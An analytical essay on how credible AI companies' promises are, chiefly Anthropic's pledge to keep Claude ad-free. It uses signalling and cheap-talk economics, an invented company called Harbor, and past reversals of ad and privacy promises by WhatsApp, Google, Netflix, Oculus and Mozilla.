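Milgrom and Roberts (1984), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, formalized this idea in a model in which repeat purchases are crucial. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, explain the mechanism. A good product gets more repeat sales, so each first-time customer a commercial brings in is worth more to its maker. That maker can afford to spend sums on advertising that the maker of a bad product would never recover, so buyers can infer quality from the spending even if the commercial contains no facts. This inference requires that buyers can judge the product after using it.

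By this reasoning, the Super Bowl campaign was decent evidence that Anthropic expected people to like Claude, but weaker evidence that Claude would stay free of ads. A company could recover the cost of such a campaign whether it planned to keep the promise and rely on loyal subscribers or to gather users now and show them ads later. Forrester raised the latter possibility in February and predicted that Claude's ad-free status was probably temporary.

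Anthropic's ad campaign made it more damaging for the company to abandon its pledge to keep Claude ad-free, because rivals could replay the ads. *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the campaign's slogan as "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude." The money Anthropic spent on the campaign doesn't restrain it, however, because staying ad-free won't recover that money. Klein and Leffler point out that sunk costs are irrelevant to a firm's later choices.

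A promise about the future fits poorly into Nelson's scheme. Someone signing up for Claude can see that it has no ads today but can't inspect next year's version. If a company slanted the answers towards a sponsor, customers might never find out, however long they used the product, and a customer who doesn't know about a breach has no reason to leave. Deception seems to be more common where buyers can't check. Nelson reports that in the first half of 1965 the FTC found 58 advertisements deceptive about a product's quality, all concerning qualities that buyers discover only through use.

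### How much a free promise can convey

A company can publish a pledge on its blog for almost no money. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the extreme case, which economists call cheap talk, where an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot verify it before acting. With no repeat purchases or later detection in the model, only overlapping interests keep the sender honest. The paper shows that the sender can then convey only the rough category the truth falls into, and that messages carry more information when the two sides want more similar things.

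An invented example shows how rough the categories can be. Harbor's owner knows the chance that ads will arrive within three years, and customers think any figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The owner wants them to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, so they can't trust an exact number. They can trust the owner to choose truthfully between two statements, "we don't expect ads" when the chance is below 70% and "ads are likely" when it is above. Customers who hear the first statement estimate the chance at 35%, the middle of its range, and those who hear the second estimate it at 85%. An owner whose true figure is 70% wants them to believe 60%, which is 25 points from either estimate, and so gains nothing by lying. If the owner wanted customers to believe a figure 25 or more points below the truth, they could learn nothing from any statement.

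According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the interests of sender and receiver are directly opposed, both do no better than if the sender's message had carried no information. Harbor's position is probably close to this case, because almost any company gains when customers believe it will never show ads, whatever it plans to do.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), a laboratory test of the theory, confirmed that less information gets through when interests diverge, but found that senders revealed somewhat more of the truth than the theory predicts. Companies also lose something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and messages that cannot be false at the other. A marketing pledge falls somewhere between them, depending on how much the company would lose by breaking it.

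### Harbor's sums

A company that cares only about money keeps a pledge when

q × L > A

A is the present value (the worth today) of the future revenue from breaking the pledge. L is the present value of the customers the company would lose if they noticed the breach, and q is the chance that they would notice.

Suppose Harbor has 100 million free users, each worth $5 a year in ads, and 10 million subscribers who each pay $200 a year. These numbers are invented. Ads would bring in $500 million a year, and subscriptions bring in $2 billion. If both streams would last equally long, we can compare the yearly figures instead of present values. Assuming customers notice every breach, breaking the promise loses money only if more than 25% of subscribers leave, because a quarter of subscription revenue is $500 million.

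The $5 is high by current standards. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's ads were bringing in an annualized $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is between $1.70 and $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, though many of them see no ads. But the rate was $1 billion at the end of August, so A is rising quickly. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of this kind of pressure in The New York Times, arguing that companies often begin with strict rules and reshape them as the need for revenue grows, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*.

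The table shows the share of subscribers who would have to leave before breaking the promise stopped paying.

| Invented company | Yearly ad revenue | Yearly subscription revenue | If customers always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | $500 million | $2 billion | 25% | 50% |
| Harbor, with ads worth $2 a user | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% | 20% |
| Harbor, with ads worth $15 a user | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 75% | Breaking always pays |
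| Harbor, with 40 million subscribers | $500 million | $8 billion | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Harbor, with 2 million subscribers | $500 million | $400 million | Breaking always pays | Breaking always pays |

The chance of notice matters as much as the number of subscribers. If customers would notice only one breach in four, keeping the promise would break even only if Harbor expected every subscriber to leave over a breach they noticed. The chance of notice, q, is close to 1 for a sponsored link but far lower for tilted recommendations or a quiet misuse of conversations. Reputation can therefore support a promise to show no ads much better than a promise that ads will not influence the answers.

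A delay in discovering a broken promise also helps the company. At a discount rate of 5%, if subscribers found out only after five years, the share who would have to leave for good to make the promise worth keeping would rise from 25% to about 32%, because Harbor would keep their money in the meantime.

Switching costs, the money, time or stored data a customer loses by moving to a rival, lower L. Suppose 30% of Harbor's subscribers would leave over ads if moving were effortless, but half of them stay because rebuilding years of saved conversations is too much trouble. Only 15% leave, and Harbor gains overall from running the ads. These costs grow as people use the product, so the same promise protects a customer less in its fifth year than in its first.

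The 25% figure also makes the promise look stronger than it is, because it counts revenue where Klein and Leffler would count profit. If each subscriber costs $80 a year to serve, Harbor earns only $120 from each, and about 42% would have to leave to cancel out the ad revenue. Ads can also push free users into paying. If just 1% of Harbor's free users subscribed to avoid ads, the extra $200 million would raise the 25% threshold to about 35%. Losing free users would lower the threshold, since people who leave don't see ads. If a fifth of them left, ad revenue would fall to $400 million and the 25% threshold would fall to 20%.

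A company can also break its promise in a way that drives away fewer subscribers. If Harbor put ads only in its free version, subscribers would never see one. They would leave only if they objected on principle or feared that their own plan would get ads too, and it's hard to imagine a quarter of them doing so. OpenAI shows ads only on its free and cheapest plans, so its most valuable subscribers don't see them.

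Anthropic's business revenue gives it a reason to keep its promise of no ads for free users only if business customers would see a breach as a sign of how Anthropic might treat them. Klein and Leffler allow that a firm's whole product line can guarantee each of its products, but only if customers who are let down by one product stop buying the others. A law firm that pays for Claude and sees no ads has little reason to cancel because a student on the free version sees some. This weakens the otherwise appealing argument that a company with so much business revenue would never risk its name for ads.

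On these numbers, the most credible promise comes from a company that earns a good profit on many subscribers, has few free users to show ads to, and makes it easy for customers to leave. A company with a vast free audience has a strong incentive to drop the promise, even if it is worded identically.

### What rivals add and take away

Competitors raise q, the chance that customers notice a broken promise, when the breach is visible. If Anthropic put ads in Claude, OpenAI would presumably have a commercial ready within days, and it could draw on Anthropic's own marketing. Competitors also raise L, the business lost when customers notice, because people are more likely to leave when someone is pointing them to an alternative.

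A rival that earns money from ads also makes staying ad-free more expensive. The rival can spend that money on a better free model or higher message limits, and the ad-free company then loses free users who might have become subscribers. In the formula, A grows because ads would now bring in revenue and also stop that loss.

The effect on L can be just as large. In the earlier example, Harbor lost 15% of its subscribers because they could switch to an ad-free assistant. If every assistant carried ads, perhaps 3% would give up assistants altogether and the rest would complain but stay. The last company without ads attracts the people who dislike ads most, but they would have no ad-free assistant to switch to if it started showing ads too.

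People who can afford a paid plan can switch to a rival's ad-free one, so users of free plans would be the first to run out of ad-free alternatives. Forrester notes that Microsoft has had ads in what is now Copilot since September 2023 and that Google began testing them in AI Mode, its AI search feature, in May 2025. But Claude, Perplexity and the Gemini app still had no ads in early December 2026, so users of free plans still had alternatives.

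### The February campaign

Claude's Super Bowl campaign looked like a success at the time. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, used estimates from Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores. Claude had about 63,000 downloads a day in mid-January, more than 170,000 on Super Bowl Sunday and 225,000 on 17 February. In the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% above their mid-January level, while ChatGPT's were down 2%, Gemini's 12% and Perplexity's 18%. Ariel concluded that the promise of no ads had appealed to consumers who have a choice.

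The figures suggest that the campaign worked as marketing, but they are much weaker evidence that people left ChatGPT because of ads. ChatGPT had 56 million downloads in January, or about 1.8 million a day, so a 2% fall is roughly 36,000 a day. Claude gained about 130,000. Even if everyone who passed over ChatGPT that week chose Claude, they would account for little more than a quarter of its gain.

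Daily use rose much less than downloads. The bank BNP Paribas found that Claude's daily active users rose 11% after the game and ChatGPT's rose 2.7%, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%*. Installing a free app takes a few seconds, and many people keep two assistants on their phones.

The added revenue was also small. Ariel estimated that Claude's daily net app revenue doubled from $270,000 to a peak of $545,000. If that increase lasted a full year, it would be worth about $100 million, or 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace.

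Longer-run data suggest other causes. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's share of US daily users among the top seven chatbot apps rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February. It credits the rise largely to product improvements and app-install campaigns. ChatGPT's share fell from 57% in August to 42% in February, but its US daily users had been declining for four months, since before OpenAI announced ads. Gemini gained the most, roughly doubling its share to 25%.

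Apptopia's head of research, Tom Grant, considers churn, the share of users who stop using an app, a better signal than downloads. Claude's churn fell from 55% in August to 36% in February, but Anthropic did not make its ad-free pledge until February. ChatGPT still had the lowest churn, at 25%.

A larger event followed at the end of February, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI became a national story and OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had rejected. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported that users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to deleting their accounts. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that some of those leaving also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald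 Trump. By March, app rankings could not show how many people had switched because of ads.

A more serious problem with using this episode to estimate L is that neither company had broken a promise. Anthropic was keeping the one it had made, and OpenAI had introduced ads but had never promised to do without them. The February figures show how people respond to a new promise and to a rival's mockery, not how a company's own customers respond when they discover it has broken its word.

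### What people tell pollsters and what they do

In early February, Forrester surveyed 409 users of AI assistants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 83% said they would keep using free versions that had ads. Only 6% said they would move to a paid plan. Forrester drew the sample from its own online panel and did not weight it to match the population, but Communicate Online reports that consumer research cited by the marketing firm WARC reached a similar figure, with about four in five users willing to accept ads in return for free access. However, EMARKETER reports that 63% of US adults told the polling company Ipsos that ads in AI search results make them trust the results less.

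Both can be true, because people keep using many things they don't fully trust, especially free ones. The question for Harbor's owner is whether distrust leads subscribers to cancel, and these polls mostly asked about free access.

OpenAI's evidence is favourable to ads but thin. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported in March that there was "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed the ads. OpenAI didn't define the metrics or say how large a change they could have detected. The test was about six weeks old and limited to the United States, and OpenAI was using the result to justify expanding its ad business. Low dismissal rates are also ambiguous, since people ignore ads they dislike.

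Usage figures are harder to dismiss. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August and more than 1.2 billion by 21 October, while it was expanding ads to new countries. ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads, and nobody outside the company can measure that. But growth of 20% in under two months would be surprising if ads were driving away large numbers of free users. OpenAI may have better evidence in the share of free users who have accepted fewer daily messages to turn off ads.

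*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, took 258 conversations, put the same ad at different points in or around the chatbot's answer, and asked people to compare the versions. Positions that made the ad easier to notice tended to be less popular overall. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted preferences towards placing it at the end. Every version contained an ad, so the study can't show how many people would leave to avoid one. But if people dislike ads more when they notice them, a company has a commercial reason to make them less noticeable, which would lower q and L together.

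### Perplexity gives up its ads

Perplexity, an AI search company, went in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It was among the first AI companies to run ads, placing sponsored answers beneath its chatbot's responses from November 2024, but it started phasing them out in 2025. In February 2026, its executives told the Financial Times that they had no plans for further advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*.

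Perplexity said it dropped ads to protect users' trust. One executive said that ads made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. The company is betting instead on subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. If the executive's account is right, it is good evidence for the reputation model, because Perplexity had tried ads and seen how its own users reacted.

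But the ads do not seem to have sold well. EMARKETER reports that the executive in charge left within nine months, and that Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while struggling to make money from AI search. Most of its revenue already came from subscriptions. In the formula, A was small and subscribers made up most of what the company had to lose, so even a modest worry about trust would have been enough to decide the matter.

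Perplexity didn't obviously gain users by dropping the ads. Its share of US daily users peaked at about 6% in October 2025 and fell below 2% by February, according to Apptopia. This makes it harder to argue that giving up ads draws many customers to a company, but it doesn't show that users were indifferent to ads, because Perplexity was competing with Google over those months.

Perplexity has also promised very little. "No plans" is a statement of intent, and TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) described the change as temporary from the start. The company has not yet had to give up a lucrative advertising business.

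## Promises on ads and privacy that earlier technology companies reversed

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude was ten months old, and the company had not yet had a strong reason to break it. Older consumer technology companies made similar promises, then went through takeovers, slow growth and changes of management. WhatsApp's history is the longest and best documented of these.

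### WhatsApp

WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, came to dislike ads while working at Yahoo, so they charged users about a dollar a year instead. Koum explained this approach in a post called "Why we don't sell ads", which Threema's *Online Ads and Data Privacy* (2025) dates to 18 June 2012. "Your data isn't even in the picture," he told users. Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014), which reprinted the post, reports that WhatsApp showed new users a page linking to it. Koum described what WhatsApp was doing and why, but he did not say that it would never sell ads.

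In February 2014, WhatsApp's founders agreed to sell the company to Facebook (now Meta), which earned nearly all its money from ads. In a post that NDTV reprinted, Koum assured users that they could "still count on absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". One of WhatsApp's investors wrote in Sequoia Capital's *WhatsApp Milestone* that Facebook had told the founders the app would stay ad-free. On 17 March, Koum went further in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*: "Our principles will not change." The FTC then warned both companies that they had to keep honouring WhatsApp's privacy promises after the sale.

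WhatsApp dropped its one-dollar annual fee in January 2016. The company said it did so because many of its nearly one billion users had no debit or credit card (Fortune, 2016). The fee was little money to Facebook, but the founders had planned to rely on it to run WhatsApp without ads.

WhatsApp went back on its privacy promise on 25 August 2016, when it announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems, partly so that Facebook could show those users more relevant ads. Koum's March 2014 post had listed things WhatsApp did not collect, such as birthdays, home addresses and locations. Phone numbers were not on the list, so sharing them did not contradict it. The change is much harder to reconcile with Koum's promise that WhatsApp would keep operating "independently and autonomously". WhatsApp presented the change as the first update to its terms in four years and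 asked users to tap "Agree". In the same announcement, it spoke of an experience without "third-party banner ads", which leaves room for other kinds of ads.

The change led to a fine in 2017 for misleading merger officials, not for breaking a promise to users. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts, although its staff knew this was possible. The Commission said its decision was unrelated to privacy or consumer protection, and it let the merger stand. The fine was about 0.5% of the $22 billion Facebook paid for WhatsApp. In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million under European data protection law for failing to tell users clearly how it handled their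 data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. That fine did not depend on what Koum had promised either.

Of WhatsApp's two founders, Acton left in September 2017 and Koum the following year. In a Forbes interview quoted by Gruber (2018), Acton said he had proposed charging perhaps a tenth of a penny per message after a large free allowance. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that it wouldn't scale. Facebook preferred targeted ads in Status, WhatsApp's feature for disappearing photos and videos. The Independent reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had assured the founders they would face no pressure to make money for five years. Facebook announced its plan to sell ads in August 2018, about four and a half years after agreeing to buy WhatsApp. By then growth in Facebook's main app was slowing, according to a Wall Street Journal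 report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's New Message to WhatsApp*.

David Marcus, who had run Facebook's messaging business, gave a different account. He said the company had gone to unprecedented lengths to shield WhatsApp's founders and had supported encryption, according to Axios' *What they're saying* (2018).

WhatsApp's founders had tried to protect themselves by contract. Acton told Forbes that a clause let them collect all their Facebook stock early if the company introduced money-making features without their consent. When Acton invoked it, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring such features. Acton left anyway, giving up about $850 million in stock, according to Fox Business' *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal*. The clause would have cost Facebook money only if the founders could prove that the company had begun "implementing"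 the features it was plainly planning.

In early 2020, Facebook shelved its plan for ads in WhatsApp and disbanded the team working on it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Vestact's *Facebook Keeps Ads Off Whatsapp*. Marketing Brew (2025) reports that in 2023 Meta was still denying any interest in WhatsApp ads. On 16 June 2025, more than eleven years after the February 2014 promise, Meta announced ads in WhatsApp's Updates tab, which holds Status and a broadcasting feature called Channels.

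It is unclear whether the promise caused that delay, but the design of the ads is some evidence that it had an effect. Koum had ruled out ads "interrupting your communication", and in AdNews' *WhatsApp makes a move into the ad space* (2025) a Meta vice president, Nikila Srinivasan, uses very similar language, describing a business "that does not interrupt your personal chats". Still, Meta had other reasons to keep ads out of chats. It cannot read encrypted messages to choose ads for them, and users could easily switch to rival apps.

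The timing suggests that the presence of WhatsApp's founders mattered more than their promises. Koum announced his departure at the end of April 2018, and Facebook announced the ads three months later. But that doesn't explain why Facebook shelved the ads in 2020, when neither founder was there to object. Facebook must have had another reason by then, perhaps fear of losing users or better uses for its engineers.

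### Google's banners and browsing records

Google made its best-known promise about ads to calm worries that its new deal with AOL would let AOL's business shape Google's pages. On 22 December 2005, Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, wrote that the homepage and search results would have no banner ads, and that no "crazy, flashy, graphical doodads" would pop up around the site. She ended the promise with the word "Ever", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Marissa Mayer Calms AOL Concerns* (2005).

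Even at the time, Search Engine Watch's *Google Says Don't Worry, AOL Won't Change Us* pointed out the "wiggle room" in the wording, since a graphical ad need not be a banner. The site interviewed Mayer days later for *Revisiting The "No Banners On Google" Declaration* and learned that Google might still run other graphical formats. Within about a week, a promise that had seemed to rule out all intrusive image ads had narrowed to cover only banners.

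Mayer left Google in July 2012. Within weeks, Google put a moving ad for its own tablet on the homepage, and Search Engine Roundtable called it one of the most obtrusive the page had ever carried. In October 2013, Google began testing large banner-shaped images above search results for about 30 US advertisers. Google told eWEEK, in *Google First-Time 'Experiment' With Banner Ads in Search Causing a Stir*, that advertisers had long been able to add "informative visual elements". The promise had lasted seven years and ten months, and Google faced little more than mocking headlines for breaking it.

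According to MediaPost, Mayer also promised in the same post that business partnerships would never compromise the integrity of search results. That promise resembles OpenAI's promise of answer independence and would have been just as hard for outsiders to check.

In June 2016, Google deleted a less visible promise from its policy. After it completed its purchase of the ad network DoubleClick in 2008, its policy had been to keep DoubleClick's records of people's browsing separate from information that identified them, unless they opted in. The news organisation ProPublica reported the deletion four months later. Google had asked existing users to agree to combining the data, which arguably honoured the opt-in exception, but it made this the default for new accounts, so the promise protected only people who had joined before the change.

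### Netflix, Oculus and Mozilla

In 2016, Fortune's coverage of the end of WhatsApp's fee cited Netflix as an admired company that sold no ads. Netflix told shareholders in a July 2019 letter that being ad-free was a deep part of its brand, and it dismissed speculation that it would start selling ads. In April 2022 it reported losing 200,000 subscribers in a quarter, its first loss in more than a decade, and its share price fell by about 35% in a day. That same week Reed Hastings, the co-founder who had long defended the policy, said Netflix would consider a cheaper plan with ads. Netflix launched the plan in the United States in November and presented it as a choice for people who wanted a lower price.

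Existing Netflix subscribers still saw no ads, and the company went on to gain subscribers. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT's tiers. Netflix's experience suggests that a company can end an ad-free policy without losing many customers if those already paying still see no ads.

Facebook agreed to buy Oculus, which makes virtual reality headsets, in March 2014. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, guaranteed on Reddit that people would not need to log into Facebook every time they used a headset. Luckey left in 2017. In August 2020, Facebook announced that new users would need a Facebook account and that it would stop supporting separate Oculus accounts in 2023. It presented the change as a simpler way to find friends and play together. Luckey then said that Facebook had approved his promise when he made it.

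Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had told users on an FAQ page that it had never sold their personal data and never would. It removed that answer in February 2025, eight months after buying an advertising company, Anonym. Mozilla explained that some laws, including California's, define a "sale" so broadly that they may cover data it shares with advertising partners, even after it removes identifying information. That explanation may be honest, but it also means Mozilla had made an absolute promise without defining what counted as a sale. Mozilla withdrew the promise, but there is no clear evidence that its handling of data changed that month.

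| Promise | Reversal | Time between | What had changed | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, February 2014: no ads interrupting communication | June 2025: ads in the Updates tab | 11 years 4 months | New owner, founders gone | Criticism and calls to switch |
| WhatsApp, March 2014: principles will not change | August 2016: phone numbers linked to Facebook | 2 years 5 months | New owner, fee gone | Complaints from privacy groups, later fines on related matters |
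| Google, December 2005: no banner ads | October 2013: banner-shaped ads in a test | 7 years 10 months | Mayer gone, "banner" read narrowly | Mocking headlines |
| Google, from 2008: browsing records kept apart from names | June 2016: combined by default for new accounts | About 8 years | Two data systems under one owner | Criticism months later |
| Netflix, July 2019: no plans for ads | November 2022: cheaper plan with ads | 3 years 4 months | Subscriber losses | None obvious |
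| Oculus, March 2014: no constant Facebook login | August 2020: Facebook account required | 6 years 5 months | New owner, Luckey gone | Lost German sales, later withdrawal |
| Mozilla, undated: never sells personal data | February 2025: promise removed | Several years | New ad business, wider legal meaning of "sale" | Hurried rewrite of its terms |

### What had changed before each reversal

Takeovers are the most common trigger for these reversals. WhatsApp and Oculus made their promises because a takeover had alarmed users. Those users were right about the danger, and the promises persuaded some of them to ignore it. The people making the promises no longer had the final say. Acton later said that he had 50 employees and outside investors to consider and, as a minority shareholder, "didn't have the full clout to say no" (Fortune, 2019). VentureBeat (2018) observed that it was never clear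 how the founders thought an advertising company would recover $22 billion without ads.

Anthropic's planned sale of shares is not a takeover, but it would bring in owners who did not make the ad-free promise.

Slowing growth can also lead a company to reverse a promise, even without a change of owner. Netflix reversed course on ads while Hastings was still there, so a reversal doesn't require a new executive. In the other cases, the person who made the promise had usually left, and a successor can drop it without looking personally dishonest. Google began testing banner ads fifteen months after Mayer left, which is too long for her departure alone to explain the test.

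Most of the companies also relied on the meaning of a single word, which was "banner" for Google and "sell" for Mozilla. WhatsApp's Updates tab is slightly different, because Meta built Status and Channels after Koum made his 2014 promise and could put ads there without touching the chats he had written about. OpenAI's tests of sponsored agents inside ChatGPT raise the same problem.

The quickest of the dated reversals took more than two years, so the absence of ads in Claude after ten months is not evidence that Anthropic's promise will last.

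### What protest achieved

Facebook retreated furthest over Oculus. Critics cited Luckey's guarantee against the company, and Germany's competition authority opened proceedings in December 2020, after Facebook had already stopped selling headsets there. In October 2021, Zuckerberg said the company was working on a way to drop the Facebook account requirement, and in August 2022 Meta introduced separate accounts, though owners still needed an account with Meta. It is unclear how much Luckey's promise contributed to these changes, because the German case rested on competition law and would have gone ahead without it.

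WhatsApp users protested in January 2021, when the company told them to accept new terms or lose access. WhatsApp had been sharing user data with Facebook since 2016, but many users believed, partly wrongly, that the sharing was about to start. In the following week, downloads of the rival app Signal rose from 246,000 to more than 8.5 million, and Telegram's rose from 6.5 million to nearly 11.9 million, according to an INSEAD case study (2022). WhatsApp postponed its deadline by three months and later said it would not cut off people who refused.

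That loss was small relative to WhatsApp's size. The two rivals together gained about 14 million downloads over the previous week, equal to 0.7% of WhatsApp's roughly two billion users, and many of those people surely kept WhatsApp. Someone who leaves a messaging app also has to persuade friends and relatives to move, while a ChatGPT user can switch alone. WhatsApp's experience therefore probably makes breaking a promise look safer than it would be for an AI company.

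Mozilla's new terms also seemed to claim broad rights over whatever people typed into Firefox. After objections, Mozilla rewrote the terms within days, but it did not restore its promise never to sell data.

After Meta announced ads in WhatsApp in 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom urged users to leave in *WhatsApp will start showing ads, switch to Signal* (2025), but Meta went ahead. Regulators may have had more effect on the timing in Europe. According to heise online's *Advertising in WhatsApp*, the Irish data protection authority said that the ads would not launch in the EU before 2026 and that it would discuss them with WhatsApp first. In a March 2026 filing quoted by PPC Land, Meta said the ads would start there within weeks. The Star's *WhatsApp introduces first major advertising features* (2025) reports that Meta, when it announced the ads, also promised never to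 sell phone numbers to advertisers or use personal messages to target ads. Because the ads broke an earlier promise, users have to decide how much to rely on these new ones.

### Promises that lasted

These cases are all famous because a company broke a promise. News outlets rarely report that a company has gone another year without ads, so a list like this can show how promises fail but not how often.

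Signal has never carried ads. Acton put $50 million into it in 2018 and helped set up the nonprofit foundation that runs it. The comparison with WhatsApp is unusually close because Acton backed both messaging apps and disliked advertising each time, so sincerity can't explain the difference between them. WhatsApp had investors and could be sold to an advertising company, whereas the Signal Foundation has no shareholders who would profit from such a sale.

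Wikipedia has also done without ads since it began in 2001, though it is among the most visited sites and could earn a great deal from them. In 2002, after one of its founders mentioned the possibility of ads, many of the Spanish edition's volunteers left and started a rival encyclopedia. They could take the existing articles with them because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text, an option few companies give dissatisfied users.

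Signal and Wikipedia are both nonprofits that rely mainly on donations, so it is hard to say whether ownership or funding has kept them free of ads. Nonprofit ownership isn't enough on its own. Mother Jones is a nonprofit magazine, and its article on WhatsApp said that ads supply part of its revenue. A nonprofit foundation also owns Mozilla, but most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Charging customers isn't enough either, since Netflix's subscribers were already paying when it introduced ads.

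An organisation that has no shareholders and does not depend on advertisers seems to have less to gain from breaking its promise and fewer people pressing it to do so. But it still needs a steady supply of donations. Signal estimated in 2023 that it would soon need about $50 million a year, so Acton's original contribution would cover roughly one year. Privacy International's *What the app?* notes that private messaging is expensive to run and that people are not used to paying for it.

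Judged by the revenue given up, Wikipedia's refusal to run ads is the strongest candidate for a binding promise among those discussed here. But the written promise itself may have little effect, because Wikipedia's volunteers and donors would probably object to ads just as loudly without it.

### How often companies keep their promises

A fair count of reversed promises has to start from a list compiled before anyone knew how the promises would turn out. No such list exists for marketing pledges about ads or privacy, and the nearest equivalent comes from climate policy. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from the main international survey in which companies report on climate, and kept those that ran for more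 than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or the energy it bought.

Of these firms, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the outcomes were known, and Jiang and colleagues classed these targets as "disappeared".

Some of those 320 firms had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But among firms with targets for total emissions, 63% of those that went silent about their targets would have missed them, judging by their own emissions figures. If that share held for all 320, about 290 firms missed their targets, or 28% of the sample instead of 8.5%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

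The researchers found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures and of none of the targets that disappeared. All three firms in the news had admitted failure in their own reports, compared with only a third of all failed firms with available reports. Firms that missed their targets had no significant fall in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings compared with those that met them, even though announcing a target had improved a firm's media sentiment and ratings.

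Some evidence suggests that publicity changes this. FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose failures made headlines, saw their shares fall by about 4% and 6% relative to what the market would predict, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two firms are too few to prove much, and a cautious manager might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

These figures suggest that people don't always remember broken promises better than kept ones. The press covered 48 firms that met their targets and three that missed, so a count based on news reports would have put the success rate at 94%. Coverage of famous consumer brands is probably biased towards failure instead. The direction of the bias seems to depend on whether outsiders can see a breach for themselves or have to wait for the company to admit it.

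The 61% figure should not be applied to promises about ads. An emissions target has a number and an end date, so a firm can finish keeping it, whereas a company that promises never to show ads could break that promise in any later year. The firms in the climate sample also chose to set targets, reported their own results, and already had better environmental records than others in the survey. As with von Stein's treaties, many may have hit targets they would have reached anyway.

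In a newer and more favorable count, the consultancy PwC found that 84% of more than 4,000 companies had maintained or raised their climate commitments and 16% had scaled them back, according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*. This is a weaker measure, because a company that keeps a target may still be missing it.

The disappearance of targets is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies, especially to promises that users can't check, such as those about data or the slant of a chatbot's answers. Jiang and colleagues could detect the disappearances only because the same firms were surveyed about the same targets year after year. Nobody surveys AI companies this way about their promises to consumers. Such a survey would include a yearly question to OpenAI about its promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

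## AI companies' promises about training data and data retention

Promises about data are harder for users to check than promises about ads, and AI companies have had reasons to revise them sooner. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic changed its data terms twice, Meta began using AI chats to choose ads, and a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it had told users it would delete.

### Training, storage and other uses

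Suppose a woman asks Harbor about a lump in her neck. A promise about her data could cover whether Harbor trains future models on the conversation, how long it stores the conversation, or who else may use it.

When a company trains a model on a conversation, it adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit that text and a great deal of other text, so it can't simply remove one conversation afterwards. ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* explains that when Claude users withdraw their permission, the change affects only future chats, because Anthropic cannot withdraw data it has already used.

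Even if a company doesn't train on a conversation it stores, a thief could steal it, an employee could read it or a court could demand it. The company could also use it to choose ads or check for misuse, or hand it to the other side in a lawsuit.

A company can change its policy on training, retention or sale of user data without changing the others. It could store a conversation for five years and never train on it, or train on it within a week and then delete it. It could refuse to sell conversations but still use them to choose ads. Someone who reads "we don't train on your data" can't tell from that how long the company keeps it.

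### Anthropic asks consumers for their chats

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it did not train its generative models on users' material without their "explicit permission". The main exceptions in its terms were feedback people chose to send and conversations its safety systems had flagged. The default storage period was 30 days, which Anthropic had introduced in an earlier policy update. These statements described current practices, and Anthropic didn't say these practices would last.

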